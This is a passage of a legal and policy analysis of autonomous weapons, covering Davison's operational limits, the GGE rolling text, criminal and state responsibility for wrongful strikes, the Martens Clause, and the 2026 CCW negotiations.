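Armed forces already accept many of these limits. According to the ICRC's 2025 position paper, they typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. They use most of these weapons only where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception to these practices.

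This practice is good evidence that strict limits are workable, but weaker evidence that the law requires them, because armies have their own reasons for keeping control, such as protecting their troops and making sure a weapon serves the wider plan. The practice may also not last. The ICRC sees militaries investing in swarms, AI for targeting and offensive loitering munitions, and using autonomous weapons against more types of targets and in more types of situations. If commanders limited these weapons mainly because the technology was poor, they will probably relax the limits as it improves.

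The December 2025 rolling text by the GGE on LAWS would turn much of the practice into guidance. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures States should take to ensure it. A human within a responsible chain of command should assess the legal obligations. Users should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, with limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. The system should operate only within a defined perimeter and only against "military objects". States should also train operators and reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, "as much as possible".

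Most of this corresponds to Davison's parameters, and the limit on engagements covers the gap shown by the fog example. However, the draft is weaker than his test on supervision. Its measure is that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. On a literal reading, a munition with a self-destruct timer and no radio link would satisfy that measure. The timer would limit how long the munition is dangerous, but nobody could deactivate it if a bus arrived before the time was up. The general requirement of context-appropriate control might still rule out such a weapon in a town, but a State that wanted to use it could cite the list as justification.

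### Factors without a threshold

One fair criticism is that Davison names the factors without saying how much of each is enough, such as how long a "long duration" is or how wide a "wide area" is. A commander whose loitering munition may search for two hours can't work out from the seven parameters whether three hours would be unlawful. The later formula, "reasonable certainty", is closer to a standard, but it doesn't specify how certain one has to be.

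The usual reply is that the required control depends on context. Boulanin and colleagues tested fictional land, sea and air scenarios at their workshop and concluded that probably no single combination of controls suits every situation. States have moved the same way. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) report in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* that a June 2026 version of the rolling text treats the operational context as one factor in determining the appropriate level of human judgement and control.

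Their compendium, published by UNIDIR, is meant to make "context" concrete. Each scenario starts from a military situation in a fictional war and presents autonomous weapons as only one possible means of carrying out the mission. Users then vary conditions such as the presence of civilians, the reliability of intelligence and the quality of communications, each with a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask what the commander needs to know, and whether the autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one with the same intended effect. They deliberately give no legal answers.

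The method also works on Davison's mobile system. In an example not taken from the compendium, a commander wants a loitering munition to find rocket launchers along ten kilometres of road at night.

- In the favourable version, the villagers left a week ago, recent surveillance confirms it and the link is stable. An hour's search under supervision looks defensible, provided that the target profile fits launchers and little else.
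- In the adverse version, families are driving back and the enemy is jamming the link. The commander should probably use a weapon that lets a person choose each target, or wait.
- In the uncertain version, the last images are a day old and the link has dropped twice this evening. The commander could send a surveillance drone first, or cut the search to ten minutes over the one kilometre where the launchers fired last.

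The example partly supports the reply, because a fixed limit of one hour would be too loose in the adverse version and might be needlessly strict on an empty sea. But in the uncertain version, which is likely to be common in war, two conscientious commanders could make opposite decisions from the same seven parameters, and a less conscientious one could call almost any decision appropriate to the context.

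The lack of a threshold does little to weaken Davison's legal argument, since armies already have to apply the proportionality rule without a numerical threshold. But it seriously limits the chapter's use as guidance for commanders. States could reduce the problem without a universal number by requiring commanders to set a maximum area, duration and number of strikes before each activation, and to record the information they relied on. A lawyer could then at least ask, for example, why the order allowed three hours when the latest images of the road were a day old.

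## Responsibility for violations and the call for international limits

Records like these are most useful after something has gone wrong, such as the munition hitting a family's car, when investigators have to establish whether anyone broke the law and who is responsible. Davison considered the responsibility of the State, the people who programmed and activated the weapon, and the company that made it. He thought the lines of responsibility "may not always be clear", even though a person always decides to deploy the weapon.

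### The State

A State is responsible for violations by its armed forces, whether they used a rifle or an autonomous weapon. Nobody has to prove that a particular officer meant to break the law, because State responsibility doesn't generally depend on personal guilt. Davison added that a State would also be responsible for using an autonomous weapon that it had not adequately tested or reviewed. This could help investigators, who may be able to show from procurement files that testing was poor even when they can't reconstruct what the software did. This ground is weaker against the United States or Türkiye, which Article 36 does not bind.

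States would still not be responsible for some civilian deaths. The rules on proportionality and precautions depend on what the attacker could reasonably have expected. If a well-tested weapon hits a bus because of a fault that nobody could have foreseen, the State may not have committed a violation.

Even when victims have a claim, they can rarely enforce it. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity from lawsuits in Italian courts over crimes by German forces in the Second World War. Governments can bring claims on their citizens' behalf, but this is slow. Iran sued the United States in 1989 over the airliner that the USS *Vincennes* had shot down. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

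### Programmers and commanders

Criminal courts consider each person's actions and state of mind. Davison worried that autonomy separates the programmer and the commander from the strike. The programmer may not know where an army will use the weapon years later, and the commander may not know when or where it will attack.

Suppose the family's car had a long roof box, and the software misidentified the box as a rocket launcher. The programmer made a mistake in good faith, and the commander trusted a weapon that had passed its review. Neither intended to attack civilians or knew that the weapon would, and the weapon itself can't be guilty of a crime, so there may be nobody to convict.

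Davison wrote that a programmer who deliberately makes a weapon violate IHL would "certainly" be criminally liable, as would a commander who activates a weapon that cannot function lawfully in its surroundings. The claim about the commander is too strong, because Davison didn't mention what the commander knew. If the manual wrongly stated that the weapon could tell buses from troop carriers, a commander who believed it would presumably lack the guilty mind that war crimes require. Prosecuting the programmer could also be difficult, because it would require connecting work done in peacetime to a later armed conflict.

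### Is recklessness enough?

Davison also thought that a commander who activates a weapon knowing that its effects are not reasonably predictable "may be held criminally responsible" for resulting serious violations if the decision was reckless. Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk, so someone who never noticed the risk is at most negligent.

Whether recklessness is enough depends on the court. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read these words as requiring near certainty. In *Bemba* in 2009, they decided that foreseeing a possible result and accepting it was not enough.

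Article 30 gives Davison little support. In the earlier road example, the 20-hour search carried a 63% chance of at least one wrongful attack, which is high but not near-certainty. If the same weapon searched for 100 hours and met 1,000 civilian vehicles, the chance would exceed 99%. Even then, the Statute's definition of the crime would require the prosecutor to show that a commander who expected a mistake had "intentionally" directed an attack against civilians.

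Davison has better support from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". The tribunal held in 2003 that this word covers recklessness but not mere negligence, and its appeals chamber agreed in 2006. By this standard, a commander who recognised the danger to civilian cars and left the weapon running could be guilty.

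The facts of *Galić* were very different. The judges found that his troops had deliberately sniped at and shelled civilians in a campaign that he ordered, so they did not have to decide whether someone could be convicted for accepting the risk of a machine's error. The judgment also doesn't bind the International Criminal Court, which must apply its own statute. National courts are freer to follow it, and many countries have offences such as manslaughter or dereliction of duty that don't require intent to kill. Davison's cautious wording, "may", is therefore about right.

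### Manufacturers

Davison suggested that manufacturers and programmers might be accountable under product liability law for programming errors or malfunctions. Under such laws, a claimant often has to prove only that a defect caused the harm, not that there was intent or even carelessness.

Some national laws protect military contractors from liability. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a US Marine pilot who drowned because he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. The US Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about and the government didn't. If officials had approved a target profile that also fits lorries carrying pipes, the company that built the weapon to that specification would have a strong defence,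 but a much weaker one if its code departed from the specification.

Foreign victims of combat have even less chance of success. Relatives of the passengers killed by the *Vincennes* sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's air defence system. A US appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), reasoning in part that the law imposes no duty of care in combat towards people the armed forces use force against. Courts elsewhere may be more generous, but claimants would still need access to secret software to prove a defect, so product liability seems the least promising of Davison's routes.

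### The accountability gap

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that these obstacles create an accountability gap, and that this gap is a reason to ban fully autonomous weapons. They accepted that a court could convict someone who used such a weapon to commit a crime. In other cases, they argued, command responsibility, under which commanders answer for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, would not fill the gap, because a machine cannot commit a crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

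Michael Schmitt had already given the opposing view in a 2013 reply to an earlier Human Rights Watch report. He argued that someone can still be responsible when no human controls a particular engagement, since people decide how to program a weapon and whether to use it. In his view, a programmer who designs a weapon to commit a war crime is accountable, and so is a superior who knew or should have known. The ICRC wants new rules, but it also regards the commander as accountable, as its legal adviser Georgia Hinds said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

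The disagreement is partly between a claim about legal duty and a claim about punishment. A commander can keep the legal duty throughout the operation and still not be punishable when the weapon kills civilians. Human Rights Watch is right that in some cases nobody will be punishable. But this happens with ordinary weapons too, and nobody prosecuted the crew of the *Vincennes*, who fired the missiles themselves. Autonomy therefore creates a special gap in responsibility only if it makes such cases more common. It probably does, because it spreads the relevant knowledge among developers, reviewers and commanders, perhaps none of whom knows enough to be guilty.

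One alternative to a ban is a duty to keep records before each activation. This would make it harder for commanders to plead ignorance later, though it would not help where nobody could have foreseen the failure.

### The Martens Clause

Davison used the Martens Clause to bring in ethical concerns that existing rules might not cover. The clause is named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the 1899 Hague peace conference, and a version now appears in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I. It provides that in cases not covered by treaties, civilians and combatants remain protected by customary law, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". For Davison, this means a State can't assume a new weapon is lawful simply because no treaty prohibits it.

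Davison's ethical concern is that people may become so distant from an attack, in time and space, that computer processes effectively replace their decision to kill. This would be troubling even if the weapon never hit the wrong target. Hinds made the same argument to NPR, calling the problem "not something that you can fix with better technology".

Davison wrote that there is "a sense of deep discomfort" with weapons beyond human control. He cited an ICRC statement and two open letters published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, including one from AI and robotics researchers. These show that some experts were worried, but they are weak evidence of wider public opinion. Later polling partly supports his case. In a December 2018 Ipsos survey of 26 countries, commissioned by campaigners for a ban, 61% of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. But in experiments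 published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz had found that Americans became more willing to accept such weapons if they protected US troops. If opinion depends this much on how the question is put, it is hard to say what public conscience dictates.

Lawyers disagree about what the Martens Clause can do. On the narrowest reading, it only confirms that customary law still applies where no treaty does. On the broadest, a weapon can be unlawful simply because it offends humanity or public conscience, as Human Rights Watch argued about fully autonomous weapons in 2018. Schmitt and Thurnher treated the clause as a failsafe for gaps in the law, and thought it unlikely to prohibit a weapon that complied with the many existing treaties.

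Courts have taken an intermediate view of the Martens clause. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology", but did not use it to declare those weapons unlawful in all circumstances. In *Kupreškić* (2000), the Yugoslavia tribunal denied that humanity and public conscience were independent sources of law, but used them to help interpret unclear rules.

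That middle reading is enough to support what Davison wrote, since he never claimed that the clause bans autonomous weapons. It could also matter in practice where the law is unclear, for example on whether a commander must assess every strike that could follow activation, because the clause favours the reading that better protects civilians. The clause is too uncertain to support a prohibition by itself, so States would have to agree to one.

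### The limits the ICRC wants

Davison ended by urging States to begin deciding where "internationally agreed limits must be placed", and added that ethics might call for further limits. He didn't specify what the limits should be or whether a treaty should set them.

The ICRC did both in May 2021. It recommended new, legally binding rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force against people. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful under restrictions, such as allowing them only where there are no civilians. The restrictions largely match Davison's operational parameters, including human supervision, but also limit the scale of use. Most of these recommendations follow from Davison's chapter, except for the ban on using autonomous weapons against people. A soldier who is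 fighting is a lawful target, so prohibiting one means of attacking that soldier would be new law.

In August 2026 the ICRC told the expert group that the group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but lacked two provisions, one of which was the ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC's proposed wording covers any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", much like the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine ban treaty. It would also cover systems whose target profile represents people in some other way. A weapon that recognises tanks would still be allowed, although its strikes would kill the crew.

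The ICRC found it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which anti-personnel autonomous weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. The weapons might kill civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also feared that police forces would acquire them, and that armed groups and criminals would misuse them.

The ICRC has the better argument about sentry guns unless the gun can reliably recognise surrender or an operator is watching closely enough to stop it. A defender of these guns could answer that some borders are fenced off and only enemy soldiers would ever enter, which deals with the risk to civilians but not with the risk to a soldier who crosses the fence to surrender.

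The other missing provision would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships, because other objects may have returned to civilian use by the time of the strike. Earlier versions of the group's text included this restriction. The restriction would have a real military drawback, because an army could no longer use an autonomous weapon against requisitioned lorries or a farmhouse with a gun crew inside, though it could still attack them with weapons for which a person chooses the target.

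### The September 2026 report

The expert group had produced little in its early years. According to Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, the group's main conclusion in May 2023 was that States must not use these weapons if they cannot be used in compliance with IHL. As Article 36 complained, this is circular. Later that year, States asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which allowed both supporters and opponents of a treaty to take part. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 States declared in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 did so a year later.

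The group adopted its final report by consensus. The official date is Friday 4 September 2026 because the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing late, but Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dated the agreement to Saturday.

Changes in the final hours weakened the text. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), *The Washington Post* found that the United States and Russia had forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, added that diplomats from the two countries had deleted language requiring "predictable and reliable" operation in the last 15 hours. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, so who insisted on each change is less certain than the outcome. If the account is right, the text no longer required predictability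 and reliability, the two properties that Davison had treated as central to human control.

The wording on human control also seems to have become looser. The December 2025 draft called for "human judgement and control". On 4 September 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control", which suggests that the latest draft no longer clearly did so. In the United Nations transcript from that evening, Türkiye's delegate referred to "control and human judgment", so the group had probably not made the change. A State could argue that "control" without "human" includes control by software, such as a program that keeps the weapon inside a set area. Davison's definition of control, which starts from the user's intention, would make that argument harder, but he did not write it as treaty text.

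Delegations disagreed even over verbs. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that he had removed one paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty and rejected it, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Türkiye then stated for the record that "must" referred only to each State's existing obligations, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

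Human Rights Watch, which supports a treaty, criticised the report in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) for not fully reflecting the group's progress, but still considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The Review Conference of the CCW, which began on 16 November, had to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that more than three quarters of the convention's 128 parties supported a treaty. The ICRC wanted States to draft the rules within a year.

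NPR reported that the United States instead proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. This fits its long-standing view that existing IHL provides the necessary rules. Russia held up the opening day by objecting to the agenda and later resisted any commitment to negotiate.

Løvold, who writes for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, described how the majority made concessions on the last night. The proposal was weakened from a protocol to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still called on States to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

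States agreed early on Saturday 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. It may or may not be legally binding, according to NPR and an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, acknowledged that people could view the outcome optimistically or pessimistically. In her foreword to the 2017 UNODA collection, she had seen an "emergent consensus" against delegating targeting decisions entirely to machines.

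The Swiss view has some basis, since the earlier mandate was only for experts to formulate elements and the new one is for an actual instrument. But any party can still block the text or keep it from being binding. Unless Russia and the United States change their positions, the most likely result by 2028 is a set of guidelines that restates existing law.

Løvold concluded that States which want binding rules will have to look outside the CCW. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines, a group of governments negotiated the 1997 treaty outside it, without the United States or Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could include both of the ICRC's missing provisions, but it would not bind States that refused to join, probably including some of those most likely to build the weapons.
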